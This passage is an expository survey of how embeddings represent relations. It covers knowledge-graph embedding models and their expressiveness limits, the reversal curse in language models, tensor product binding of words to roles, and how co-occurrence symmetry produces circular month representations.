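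With an inner product, one head can also score high with several tails that are not close to each other, just as one query can match several documents. This is also why ComplEx cannot chain relations. A high score does not determine the tail's exact position, so it does not determine what a second step will reach.

Box models use regions of the vector space. In BoxE, each relation has a head box and a tail box, and each entity has a position and a second vector called a bump. BoxE treats a fact as true if the head's position plus the tail's bump lies in the head box, and the tail's position plus the head's bump lies in the tail box. Without the bumps, BoxE would check the two entities separately. It would then accept Nairobi as the capital of Nepal, because Nairobi can be a capital and Nepal can have one.

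A box can hold many points, so Anne's sons can each have a different point. A relation whose two boxes are identical is symmetric. If the boxes of "capital of" lie inside those of "city in", every capital is also a city in its country.

The table shows which patterns each model can represent. "One rule" means that the model can represent a single rule of this kind but not always several at once. The "one-to-many" entries follow from the arguments above, and all other entries come from Ceylan.

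| Pattern | Example | TransE | RotatE | ComplEx | BoxE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | cousin of | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Inverse | parent of, child of | one rule | yes | yes | yes |
| Composed | mother's brother is uncle | one rule | one rule | no | no |
| One-to-many | mother of | no | no | yes | yes |
| Hierarchical | capital of implies city in | no | no | one rule | yes |

Combining just a few rules can force an embedding model to accept false ones. A mother's mother and a mother's father are both grandparents. In TransE, this means that mother + mother = grandparent and mother + father = grandparent, so "mother" and "father" must be the same vector. Bilinear models such as ComplEx have a similar problem with hierarchies. "Mother of" and "father of" both imply "parent of", but a bilinear model that represents both rules must also make "mother of" imply "father of" or the reverse.

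### What full expressiveness proves and what it costs

A model is fully expressive if, for every way of labelling candidate facts as true or false, some choice of vectors separates the true ones from the false ones. RESCAL, ComplEx and BoxE are fully expressive, but TransE and RotatE are not.

A short proof shows that RESCAL can represent any set of facts. Each entity gets a one-hot vector, and each relation gets a matrix M with a 1 in row i and column j if entity i has the relation to entity j, and a 0 otherwise. If h and t are the vectors of two entities, the score hᵀMt is the matrix entry for that pair. But these matrices just store the whole database. For WN18RR, a standard test set with 40,943 WordNet concepts, this takes about 1.7 billion numbers per relation.

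The proof for BoxE needs a similarly large number of dimensions, equal to the number of entities times the number of relations. It makes each false fact fail by reserving a dimension in which the head's bump pushes the tail out of the box. For WN18RR, with 11 relations, that comes to 450,373 dimensions, while practical models have around 200. These counts come from particular constructions, and a real graph may need far fewer dimensions.

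A bilinear model with few dimensions has a rank bottleneck. For each head and relation, it scores every possible tail. These lists of scores are the rows of a table whose rank is at most d, the embedding dimension, so a 200-dimensional model of WN18RR has to generate 450,373 rows of 40,943 scores from 200 numbers per row. The model ranks tails as a search engine ranks documents, so sign rank and Radon's theorem limit it in the same way.

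Representing rules can take more dimensions than representing the facts alone. Suppose each pair of three languages has speakers in common, but no one speaks all three. Intervals on a line can't represent these three groups of speakers, because three intervals that overlap in pairs always share a point. *Knowledge Base Embeddings*, by Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues, uses the general version of this fact, Helly's theorem, to show that if classes are convex regions (those without holes or dents), then however many dimensions are used, some rules of this kind need more.

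### Why fitting the facts does not mean inferring new ones

The one-hot version of RESCAL fits every fact in the database but cannot predict new ones, because it gives any missing fact a score of 0. Bourgaux and colleagues note that, more generally, an embedding cannot predict plausible new facts if it accepts only those that follow from the database. They recommend embeddings that satisfy the rules strictly but can also accept facts that don't follow from the database.

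A model that can represent any set of facts, and can also represent a given rule, may still be unable to represent both at once. Suppose Ann likes Bob and dislikes Carl, while Dan likes Carl and dislikes Bob. BoxE can represent these four facts. It can also represent the rule that nobody both likes and dislikes the same person, by keeping the boxes of the two relations apart in some dimension, say with the head box for "likes" to the left of the head box for "dislikes". Ann's position plus Bob's bump must then lie to the left of Ann's position plus Carl's bump, so Bob's bump is smaller than Carl's in that dimension. Dan's likes and dislikes require the opposite. The same argument applies if the tail boxes are kept apart instead, so BoxE cannot represent the four facts and the rule together, however many dimensions it has.

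Schockaert wants embeddings in which any arrangement of entities that fits the known facts also fits every fact the rules imply, without forcing any other facts to hold. He says it is usually easy to make a model satisfy a given rule but hard to keep it from satisfying others too. He and Charpenay developed a model that represents relations as octagons. It can fit any graph and can exactly represent many sets of rules in which no relation appears twice in the same rule. Such rules include "your mother's brother is your uncle" but not "your father's father is your grandfather".

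They also proved a limit for a broad class of models that compare entities one coordinate at a time using convex regions. In their example, the rules make one relation hold between items that are 1, 2, 4, 5 or 6 steps apart, but not necessarily 3. Every model in the class that obeys these rules also makes the relation hold at 3 steps, roughly because a region without gaps that contains 2 and 4 also contains 3. Schockaert describes other designs that avoid the limit, but says the theoretical constructions usually need unrealistically many dimensions and are sometimes unstable under tiny changes in the coordinates. In practice, simple models like TransE often do better than more sophisticated ones.

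Cheng, Schlichtkrull and Emerson (2023), in *Are Embedded Potatoes Still Vegetables?*, measured how well trained models infer new facts. WordNet records that a potato is a solanaceous vegetable and that a solanaceous vegetable is a vegetable, but it doesn't directly record that a potato is a vegetable. Cheng and colleagues trained models on an extended version of WN18RR and tested whether they could identify the more general concepts one or more steps up. The table gives the percentage of correct first guesses.

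| Steps up | TransE | DistMult | MuRP (hyperbolic) | FuncE (regions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 76.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 10.2 |

TransE's collapse follows from its equation. If one shift leads from "potato" to "solanaceous vegetable" and the same shift leads from there to "vegetable", then a single shift must also lead from "potato" to "vegetable", which is possible only if the shift is zero. MuRP could not make the inference either, even though it uses hyperbolic space, which can represent trees with little distortion. Training also discourages the inference, because it treats indirect facts, which are missing from the data, as false. FuncE represents each concept as a region that contains the regions of more specific concepts. If "food" contains "vegetable" and "vegetable" contains "potato", then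 "food" automatically contains "potato". FuncE's accuracy still drops with each step, probably because the learned regions do not nest perfectly.

Link-prediction scores don't show these differences, and models with higher scores can even do worse on other tasks. Among six models, those with the most correct first guesses on WN18RR tended to agree least with human judgments of word similarity (the correlation between the two measures was −0.84). They also did worse on analogies, labelling parts of speech and recognising names. Six models are a small sample, but the best link predictor, rGAT, had a correlation of only 0.29 with human judgments, while TransE, with a much lower link-prediction score, reached 0.49.

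### The reversal curse in language models

Language models, which learn facts from sentences instead of a graph, also struggle with inverse relations. Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require "B is A", and called this the reversal curse. If the training text says only that A is the father of B, the model may fail to name B's father.

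A model that fails in this way may still contain the fact. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, cite work by Lin and others in which models that could not produce the answer could still pick it from a list. To study how a model that avoids the curse represents relations, they trained small transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people, with relations such as husband, son and sister. For half of the families, the training text left out who was whose father or mother. In the text about these families, a parent's name always came before the child's, so to name a child's parent, the model had to recall the names in the opposite order.

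All 27 models learned the training text perfectly, but every model with weight decay below 1 failed to infer the missing parents. Weight decay shrinks a network's weights during training, which discourages memorising. At higher settings, some models got nearly every missing parent right, while others still failed.

Kim and colleagues then compared a successful model with a failed one by training three probes on the hidden states of people's names. The first tested for a shift, as in TransE, the second for a linear map from the first person to the second, and the third, a bilinear probe, for a table of weights, as in RESCAL. Each relation has three possible answers within a family, so chance accuracy is about 33%. In the successful model, the bilinear probe was over 95% accurate in the middle layers, while the other two stayed near or below chance. In the failed model, all three did poorly.

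The bilinear probe was tested on families it had not seen, and the same kind of probe failed on the other model, so it did not simply memorise the answers. Since hᵀMt equals tᵀMᵀh, flipping the weight table M across its diagonal should turn a relation into its inverse, and the flipped table for "husband" did identify wives. Multiplying the tables for "husband" and "mother" gave a table that identified fathers, as the algebra also predicts.

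To see whether this structure affects behaviour, Kim and colleagues retrained one layer at a time to teach each model that a woman had a different husband. Both models learned the new fact. The successful model usually changed the facts that follow from it, such as who the new husband's wife is and who the children's father is, while the failed model almost never did. Across their models, the accuracy of the bilinear probe accounted for 94% of the variance in how well edits spread to related facts. This is strong evidence of a correlation, but it doesn't show that the bilinear structure causes edits to spread, because Kim and colleagues did not change the structure itself.

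Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, asked whether models fail to reverse facts because they haven't learned that "son" is the inverse of "father" or because they read and write from left to right. They trained models on invented people and, for the people in the test, stated each relation in only one direction, such as "A is the father of B". Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the order, with A first and B as the answer. "Who is the father of B?" asks for the stated fact but reverses the order.

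The models correctly answered over 95% of the questions that needed the inverse relation under the best training conditions, but at most about half of the questions that reversed the order of a stated fact. The gap between the two orders was just as large for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to learn. It nearly disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders ("A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A"). It was also almost absent in a diffusion language model, which fills in missing words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, though Zhu and colleagues say their diffusion training was not mature enough for more than a qualitative comparison.

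Zhu and colleagues conclude that the order of the text causes the curse. This seems to conflict with the successful models of Kim and colleagues, which also worked from left to right. But Zhu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, in the range where all of Kim and colleagues' models failed. Plausibly, left-to-right training causes the difficulty and strong weight decay sometimes leads a model to a representation that overcomes it, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

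Neither group tested reversal in a large model trained on ordinary text. Kim and colleagues doubt that such a model stores all its knowledge in one geometric form. They cite earlier studies which found that simple shifts and linear maps approximate how language models recall some facts.

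## Who did what to whom: keeping track of roles

A knowledge graph model stores the head and the tail of a fact as separate vectors, so it records which is which. A sentence embedding has to hold the participants and their roles in a single vector. The simplest way to build one is to add up the word vectors, but this loses the roles. If "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), they add up to (4, 3) in either order, and adding a vector for "chase" changes both totals equally. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" therefore get the same vector.

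Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network can record which item goes with which position. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that the problem arises wherever arrangement matters. For example, 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" differs from "if Q, then P".

One solution is to give every combination of word and grammatical position its own vector, such as one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object. With 50,000 words and 20 positions, that takes a million vectors, and nothing learned about cats as subjects would apply to cats as objects.

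### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this difficulty to argue against neural networks as theories of the mind. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. A symbolic system, such as a grammar or a programming language, has this property by design, because the two sentences have the same parts and the same rules apply to both. A network could treat the sentences as unrelated patterns and learn one without the other.

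Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network cannot explain why human thought is systematic unless it has an internal structure of parts and positions. They also concluded that a network with this structure is only a way of running a symbolic system, and that the symbols explain the systematicity.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky took an intermediate position, arguing that networks approximate symbolic systems without exactly being them. His main tool was the tensor product representation, which he first presented in 1987 and published in full in 1990. It describes a structure as a set of fillers, such as "cats" and "dogs", each paired with a role, such as subject or object. Each filler and each role has its own vector.

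### Binding by multiplication

Multiplying each entry of the filler's vector by each entry of the role's vector binds the filler to the role. Two vectors with two entries each give a 2 × 2 matrix. The matrices for all the pairs are then added.

Suppose that "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), as before, and that the subject role is (2, 1) and the object role is (1, 1). The table leaves out the verb.

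| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| cats as subject | 2, 1 | 4, 2 |
| dogs as object | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Sum: cats chase dogs** | 5, 4 | 5, 3 |
| dogs as subject | 6, 3 | 2, 1 |
| cats as object | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Sum: dogs chase cats** | 7, 4 | 4, 3 |

The two sentences now have different matrices. Multiplying a sentence's matrix by the vector (1, −1), which subtracts the second number in each row from the first, gives the subject. For "cats chase dogs" the result is (5 − 4, 5 − 3) = (1, 2), the vector for "cats". For "dogs chase cats" it is (7 − 4, 4 − 3) = (3, 1), the vector for "dogs". Multiplying by (−1, 2) gives the object.

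The vector (1, −1) works because its inner product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role, so multiplying by it keeps whatever fills the subject role and cancels whatever fills the object role. The same multiplication finds the subject of any sentence, including new combinations of words, so systematicity follows from the way the vectors are built.

Recovery is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that this is very likely as long as there are no more roles than entries in each role vector. Two entries are enough for subject and object, but adding a verb role requires a third entry. If the verb role had only two entries and were (3, 2), the sum of the other two roles, the calculation for the subject would return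 "cats" plus "chase".

### The cost of nesting

The number of entries in a tensor product is the filler's dimension times the role's dimension, so it grows when one sentence contains another. In "Alice thinks that cats chase dogs", the whole matrix for "cats chase dogs" fills a role in the larger sentence, so each of its entries is multiplied by each entry of another role vector. With 300 numbers per word and 10 per role, a simple sentence takes 3,000 numbers, one level of nesting takes 30,000, and two levels take 300,000.

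In 1991 Tony Plate proposed keeping the size fixed with an operation called circular convolution, which adds up the entries of the matrix along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges. Two vectors with d entries each then give d numbers instead of d². In the example, the matrix for "cats chase dogs" shrinks to 5 + 3 = 8 and 4 + 5 = 9, and the one for "dogs chase cats" to 10 and 8.

The compressed sentences still differ, but two numbers cannot determine all four entries of the original matrix. Reading out a role therefore gives the right filler plus noise from the other pairs, and a program has to remove the noise by finding the nearest word in a dictionary. This works well when the vectors are random and have enough dimensions to be nearly perpendicular. Each additional pair adds noise, so a longer or more deeply nested sentence needs more dimensions for the same reliability.

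### Do trained networks bind words to roles?

Ordinary language models don't have tensor products built in. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues tested whether networks learn something equivalent during training. Their method, DISCOVER, measures how closely a tensor product can approximate a network's vectors.

The researcher first proposes a set of fillers and roles. For the list Q, M, Z, the fillers are the letters and the roles could be "first", "second" and "third". DISCOVER then learns a vector for each filler and role, along with one linear map that turns the summed matrices into a vector of the right length. It adjusts all of these so that the output is as close as possible to the network's own vector. The researcher then replaces the network's vector with this approximation and runs the rest of the network as usual. The score is the share of test cases in which the whole output is still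 correct.

In the first experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, to compress a list of up to six letters into one vector and then write out the list in reverse. All ten reversed every new test list correctly. When each letter's role combined its position from the left and from the right, the imitations worked in at least 99.98% of cases for every copy.

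This success depended on the choice of roles. Counting positions only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked poorly, which makes sense because reversal starts with the last letter. Defining each letter's role by its neighbouring letters did worse than the two-sided positions, despite using 729 roles instead of 21, so having more adjustable values does not guarantee a better fit. Giving every letter the same role worked poorly for reversal but well for imitating networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant.

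The two-sided roles also fitted networks of three other designs, including transformers, and networks trained on two other tasks, copying a list and interleaving its two ends. The lowest average score among the twelve combinations of design and task was 97.3%.

### Seven language models and four domains

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models with publicly available weights, including Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the hidden state of its final period, the first state that can draw on the whole sentence. The network exactly reconstructed every simple sentence such as "The spy helped the poet", usually more than 85% of word lists, and usually more than half of longer sentences with varied grammar.

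The same network still reconstructed every simple sentence when given DISCOVER's imitations instead of the real hidden states. For the longer sentences, roles based on position in the word order fitted much better than roles based on grammar. The imitations even worked better than the real states. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the network reconstructed 71% of sentences from the real states and 96% from the imitations. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the real states follow a tensor product imperfectly, and that the imitation removes the noise.

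These tests show what a separate network can read from the states. To find out whether the language model itself uses the structure, the team replaced GPT-OSS's hidden states with imitations while it worked on arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They did this at all 25 layers, for every token that varied between problems. In the scheme that fitted best, each token's state held that token and all the earlier ones, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object". With the imitations, GPT-OSS's accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks.

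### Moving "clever" from the subject to the object

Since a tensor product is a sum of pairs, changing one pair takes one subtraction and one addition. McCoy and colleagues give the example of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". Subtracting the vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and adding the one for "clever" as the object's adjective makes the network behave as if the sentence were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

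They made 31 types of edit in GPT-OSS, and the output changed as intended in 90.3% of cases on average. The table gives some of the results. The adjectives, phrases and clauses come from a task in which the model rewrites a sentence in the present tense.

| Edit | Intended output |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
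| Move a letter from one list to another in code | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective to the other noun | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause ("who…") to the other noun | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase ("near the…") to the other noun | 89.2% |

Editing only a word's own state was usually enough to replace it with another word. This was much less effective for moving a word to a new role, which also required changing the states of later tokens. GPT-OSS therefore stores a word's identity mostly in that word's own state but spreads its role over the states of several tokens.

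The edits also help to settle whether the model tracks grammar or only word order. In two of the grammar tasks, edits based on sentence structure usually succeeded, while edits based only on word order usually failed. The period states of longer sentences had suggested the opposite. The difference may come from the task, since the model needs to use a sentence's grammar to make it passive but not to reach the period.

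### Word–role pairs that DISCOVER had not seen

An imitation could succeed by learning a separate vector for every pair, such as cats-as-subject, which tensor products are supposed to avoid. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while training DISCOVER. For instance, it never saw the letter C in third position. If the network's vectors for different pairs had nothing in common, DISCOVER could only guess where the letters from unseen pairs belong. Three such letters can fill three empty places in six orders, so guessing would succeed one time in six.

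DISCOVER did clearly better than guessing for almost all the networks, including all seven language models. The exceptions were a transformer trained to interleave lists and GPT-OSS doing arithmetic. In the other cases, the networks must combine words and roles in a partly regular way.

This does not show that the networks themselves can handle new combinations, because the pairs that were new to DISCOVER were in the networks' training data. McCoy and colleagues note that networks often fail when a familiar word appears in a new role. In a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was the object. A network might therefore learn a regular code for the combinations in its training data without being able to extend it to new ones, which would leave part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge unanswered.

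### What a good fit does not prove

A good DISCOVER fit doesn't show that a network multiplies filler and role vectors. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. A good fit also doesn't distinguish a full tensor product from Plate's compressed version, because Plate's method adds up the tensor product's diagonals, which is a linear map that DISCOVER can learn.

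Success with one set of roles also doesn't mean that the network uses them. Two-sided positions include left-to-right positions, so a model that uses them can imitate a network that only counts from the left. The researchers had to propose the roles themselves. A related method in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) learns the roles automatically, but it needs a single vector per sentence, which transformers do not normally provide.

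The sentences and problems came from templates, and a short conventional program could solve all the tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary prose, in which roles are often vague. McCoy and colleagues argue that the imperfect scores support Smolensky's middle position, since a true symbolic system would have responded correctly to every edit. However, some failures may be due to errors in DISCOVER rather than in the network.

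### Facts found by order of mention

When a prompt contains several facts, a model has to find the right one. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied prompts that list facts such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." and then ask what one person eats. Zhou found that when the question is "What does Bob eat?", the model's state in the later-middle layers mainly represents "the second fact" rather than Bob.

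To measure this, Zhou recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt, subtracted the state for a question about the first fact from the state for a question about the second, and averaged the differences over many lists. Zhou calls the result the ordinal vector. Reversing the order of the facts made the vector point in almost the opposite direction, even though the questions named the same people.

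The vector also works in lists with new names and foods. If a list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth." and the question is about Petra, adding the vector to the hidden state should make the model answer "amaranth". The table shows how often this kind of edit produced the intended answer in lists of four facts and in short paragraphs that mixed the facts with unrelated sentences.

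| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector from other lists | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Difference measured in the same list | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vector from other lists, in short paragraphs | 44.5% | 42.4% | 14.0% |

When a sentence has two subjects, the order of names no longer matches the order of facts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In each of the three models, the state for a question about Carol was closer to the typical state for the second fact than to the typical state for the third name in at least 96% of cases.

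The ordinal direction Zhou found encodes a place in the prompt, not the relation "eats". After rescaling, a vector computed from lists about eating worked almost as well for five other relations as vectors computed from those relations themselves. The offset between "king" and "queen", by contrast, stands for a difference in meaning. What occupies a given place depends on the prompt. A linear probe that picked out the food Bob eats could therefore be detecting "second fact", in which case it would fail if the facts were listed in another order.

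A question about a fact like "Alice loves Bob" can ask who loves or who is loved. The states grouped by the fact and by which of these two positions the question asked about. Together, these two features explained 65–82% of the variation between questions. This pattern resembles a set of roles independent of the people who fill them.

The evidence is strongest for Qwen and for tidy lists. The typical states for each position explained only 29% of the variation in Gemma, and the vector often failed in Llama. Order of mention also can't be the whole mechanism, because the model must first use the name in the question to work out which fact to look for, and the state in the early layers reflects the named person. Positions in the middle of a long list lie closer together than those at the beginning and are harder to reach, which may help explain why language models often miss information in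 the middle of long texts.

### When swapped roles look like the same meaning

A system that compares sentences by cosine similarity cannot look up roles. It needs "the lawyer saved the author" to be closer to its paraphrase, "the author was saved by the lawyer", than to "the author saved the lawyer".

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested the hidden states of four language models (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon) on 94 sets of sentences. Each set included an original sentence, a version with the roles swapped and a passive version. In all four models, the sentence with swapped roles was closer to the original than the passive sentence was. People who rated the similarity of the same sentences judged the passive sentence to be closer.

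The team also looked for the roles in other parts of the models. They wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, such as "It was the milk that the man gave the woman", in twelve grammatical constructions. They then trained a linear classifier to detect whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, and tested it on constructions it had not seen in training. With the hidden states as input, its accuracy was mostly below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. With the weights of a single attention head in BERT, it reached 79%. BERT's attention evidently captures some of the roles, but they have little influence on its overall sentence vectors.

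These older models had been trained only to predict words, not to produce sentence embeddings. Zhang and McCoy tested newer models built for that purpose, using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". Linear probes on ModernBERT and EmbeddingGemma embeddings identified the subject and the object, out of 77 occupations, with 96–100% accuracy. The roles can therefore be read from the embeddings, at least when every sentence has the same pattern and the subject is always the second word. Denning and colleagues' classifier had to recognise the same role in different constructions, which is harder.

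An embedding can encode roles recoverably even when they have almost no effect on similarity. In the worked example, a single multiplication recovers the subject of each sentence exactly, but the matrices for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Most of each matrix is the same because the sentences share their words and the two role vectors point in similar directions. Cosine similarity sums over all the entries, so the small part that distinguishes the roles barely changes the score.

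### What averaging removes

Averaging a sentence's hidden states into one vector can destroy information about roles that the separate states contain. Suppose a model adds a role vector to each word's vector. With the numbers from the example, "cats" as subject becomes (1, 2) + (2, 1) = (3, 3), and "dogs" as object becomes (3, 1) + (1, 1) = (4, 2). Each token's state shows which role its word has. But the two states add up to (7, 5), and so do the states for "dogs" as subject, (5, 2), and "cats" as object, (2, 3). The average therefore keeps the words and the roles but loses which word has which role. It can preserve that pairing only if the model combines word and role by something other than addition, such as a tensor product.

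Trained models fall between these extremes. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) shuffled texts in blocks of eight, four, two or one word and compared the averaged vectors before and after. For the language model T5, the cosine similarity between averaged contextual vectors fell from 0.906 with eight-word blocks to 0.729 with single words, so these averages keep some information about order. For T5's token vectors before the model adds context, the similarity stayed near 0.90 at every block size. Averages from GPT-2 and RoBERTa were less sensitive to order than T5's contextual ones. Embeddings of short phrases behave much like sums of their word vectors. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025), adding the vectors for "red" and "ball" approximated the embedding of "red ball" almost as well as the best method tested.

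If a search model must place a text's vector close to the vector of each of its topics and far from unrelated ones, the best choice is roughly the sum of the topic vectors, which ignores order. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) draws here on an argument that Kang and colleagues made about models that match images with captions, which have similar trouble with binding. The argument leaves room for small differences between sentences with swapped roles, and the probes could find the roles in those differences.

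Ralev and colleagues tested whether training can enlarge these differences. They trained four embedding models on ordinary search questions, then trained versions that also had to separate sentences that differed by a small change in meaning, such as an added negation, a swapped role or a reversed spatial relation. After ordinary training, the altered sentences stayed about as close to the originals as true matches did. The extra training helped with negation and spatial relations but less clearly with swapped roles.

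It also made the models worse at search. On a set of standard search tasks unlike the training data, ranking quality fell by 8–9% for the three smaller models and by 40% for the largest. Both versions were trained for the same amount of time, so the second may have seen fewer ordinary search examples, which could explain part of the loss.

Keeping a vector for every token does not fix the problem by itself. In multi-vector search, "dog" in "the dog bit the man" matches "dog" in "the man bit the dog", and every other word finds its match in the same way. Ralev and colleagues found that this method gave the altered sentences scores close to those of identical ones. A small transformer that examined the whole table of token similarities, including which token matched which, was much better at rejecting them. It did best when they trained it together with the embedding model. The separate hidden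 states contained enough information to tell the sentences apart, but taking only the best match for each word discarded that information.

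## Why calendars, history and maps appear in word vectors

Some relations, such as who did what to whom, change from sentence to sentence, but others are fixed. March always comes between February and April, and Oregon always borders Washington. Language models represent these fixed arrangements as shapes. In a plot of a model's vectors for the twelve months, along the directions in which they differ most, the months lie on a circle in calendar order. Years lie on a winding curve, and places lie on a bent sheet. Models form these shapes without being trained to do so. Co-occurrence statistics explain much of why the shapes appear, and they also produce the parallelograms behind word analogies.

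### Circles and rippled curves

The usual tool for finding such shapes is principal component analysis. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the principal components.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the hidden states of two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used networks that rebuild each hidden state from a few patterns in a large set, then grouped patterns that pointed in similar directions. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, they found one for the days of the week, one for the months and one for the years of the 20th century, each with its members in order around a circle. Mistral had circles for the days and months.

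A flat plot can hide part of the shape. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted some of the same vectors in three dimensions and found that Mistral's circles also bend up and down. GPT-2's years lie along an open, winding curve, and their order along it matches the true order almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99. In an OpenAI text embedding model, the 365 dates of the year form a bent loop, and so do the names of colours, in the order of the colour wheel.

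Anthropic researchers found a similar curve for a quantity that no word in the text names, the number of characters so far in the current line (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*). The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku needs this count to start new lines in the right place when text has a fixed width. For each count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the model's hidden states over tokens at that point in a line. The 150 averages lie on a twisting curve, and six components capture 95% of their variance.

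### From word counts to coordinates

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive these shapes for word embeddings. They start from a table with a row and a column for every word. If P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i and P_j are the words' overall frequencies, the entry for the pair is

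M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

The entry is 0 if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. For a pair that occurs together twice as often as expected, it is 2/3, close to the pointwise mutual information of log 2, or about 0.69. Unlike pointwise mutual information, it is always between −2 and 2, even for words that never occur together.

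Karkada and others showed earlier that programs like word2vec approximately learn the top eigenvectors of this table. Applying the table to a list of numbers, one per word, replaces each word's number with a weighted sum of all the numbers, using that word's row as the weights. If the result is the original list times a constant, the list is an eigenvector and the constant is its eigenvalue. An embedding with d dimensions keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is scaled to length 1, and a word's coordinate in that dimension is its number in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

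For example, suppose a table of the four seasons has an entry of 1 for each season with itself, 0.4 with the seasons before and after it, and 0.1 with the opposite season. For the list that gives winter 1, summer −1 and the other two 0, the weighted sum is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for winter, −0.9 for summer, and 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for spring and autumn. The table therefore multiplies this list by 0.9. It also multiplies the list that gives spring 1 and autumn −1 by 0.9, and the alternating list 1, −1, 1, −1 by 0.3. The fourth eigenvector gives all the seasons the same number, so it doesn't affect their relative positions.

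| Season | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Summer | −0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.67 | −0.27 |

The first two coordinates place the seasons evenly around a circle, in calendar order. The third raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers call this shape a Pringle, after the potato crisp.

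The example works because each entry depends only on how far apart the two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry, since moving both seasons forward by the same amount leaves their association unchanged. With translation symmetry, waves are always eigenvectors of a table for items on a ring. Suppose the item at position x has the number cos(kx). The items s steps before and after it have the same weight, C(s), and their numbers add up to

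cos(k(x − s)) + cos(k(x + s)) = 2 cos(ks) cos(kx).

Each such pair therefore contributes the item's own number times 2C(s)cos(ks), and this factor is the same all around the ring. This also holds for sine waves. The only condition is that the wave completes a whole number of cycles around the ring.

### Twelve months on a ring

The strength of each wave depends on how quickly the association fades with distance. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between two months in Wikipedia falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. They model it as proportional to exp(−distance/σ), where σ sets how slowly the association fades. They measure the year on a scale from −1 to 1, so six months is a distance of 1. They add the same term for the previous year, the next year and so on, because "January" near "April" can refer to the January before or after.

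Wave number n, which completes n cycles per year, then has the frequency k_n = πn. Its sine and cosine each get a component with a variance proportional to

a_n² = 2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²).

With σ = 1, the first wave has a₁² = 2/(1 + π²), or 0.184, and the second has a₂² = 2/(1 + 4π²), or 0.049. The first pair of components therefore has about 3.7 times as much variance as the second. The formula is exact only for a ring with very many items. With twelve months, the ratio is about 3.5, and the variance divides as follows.

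| Cycles per year | a_n² (many items) | Share of variance with 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.049 | 17% |
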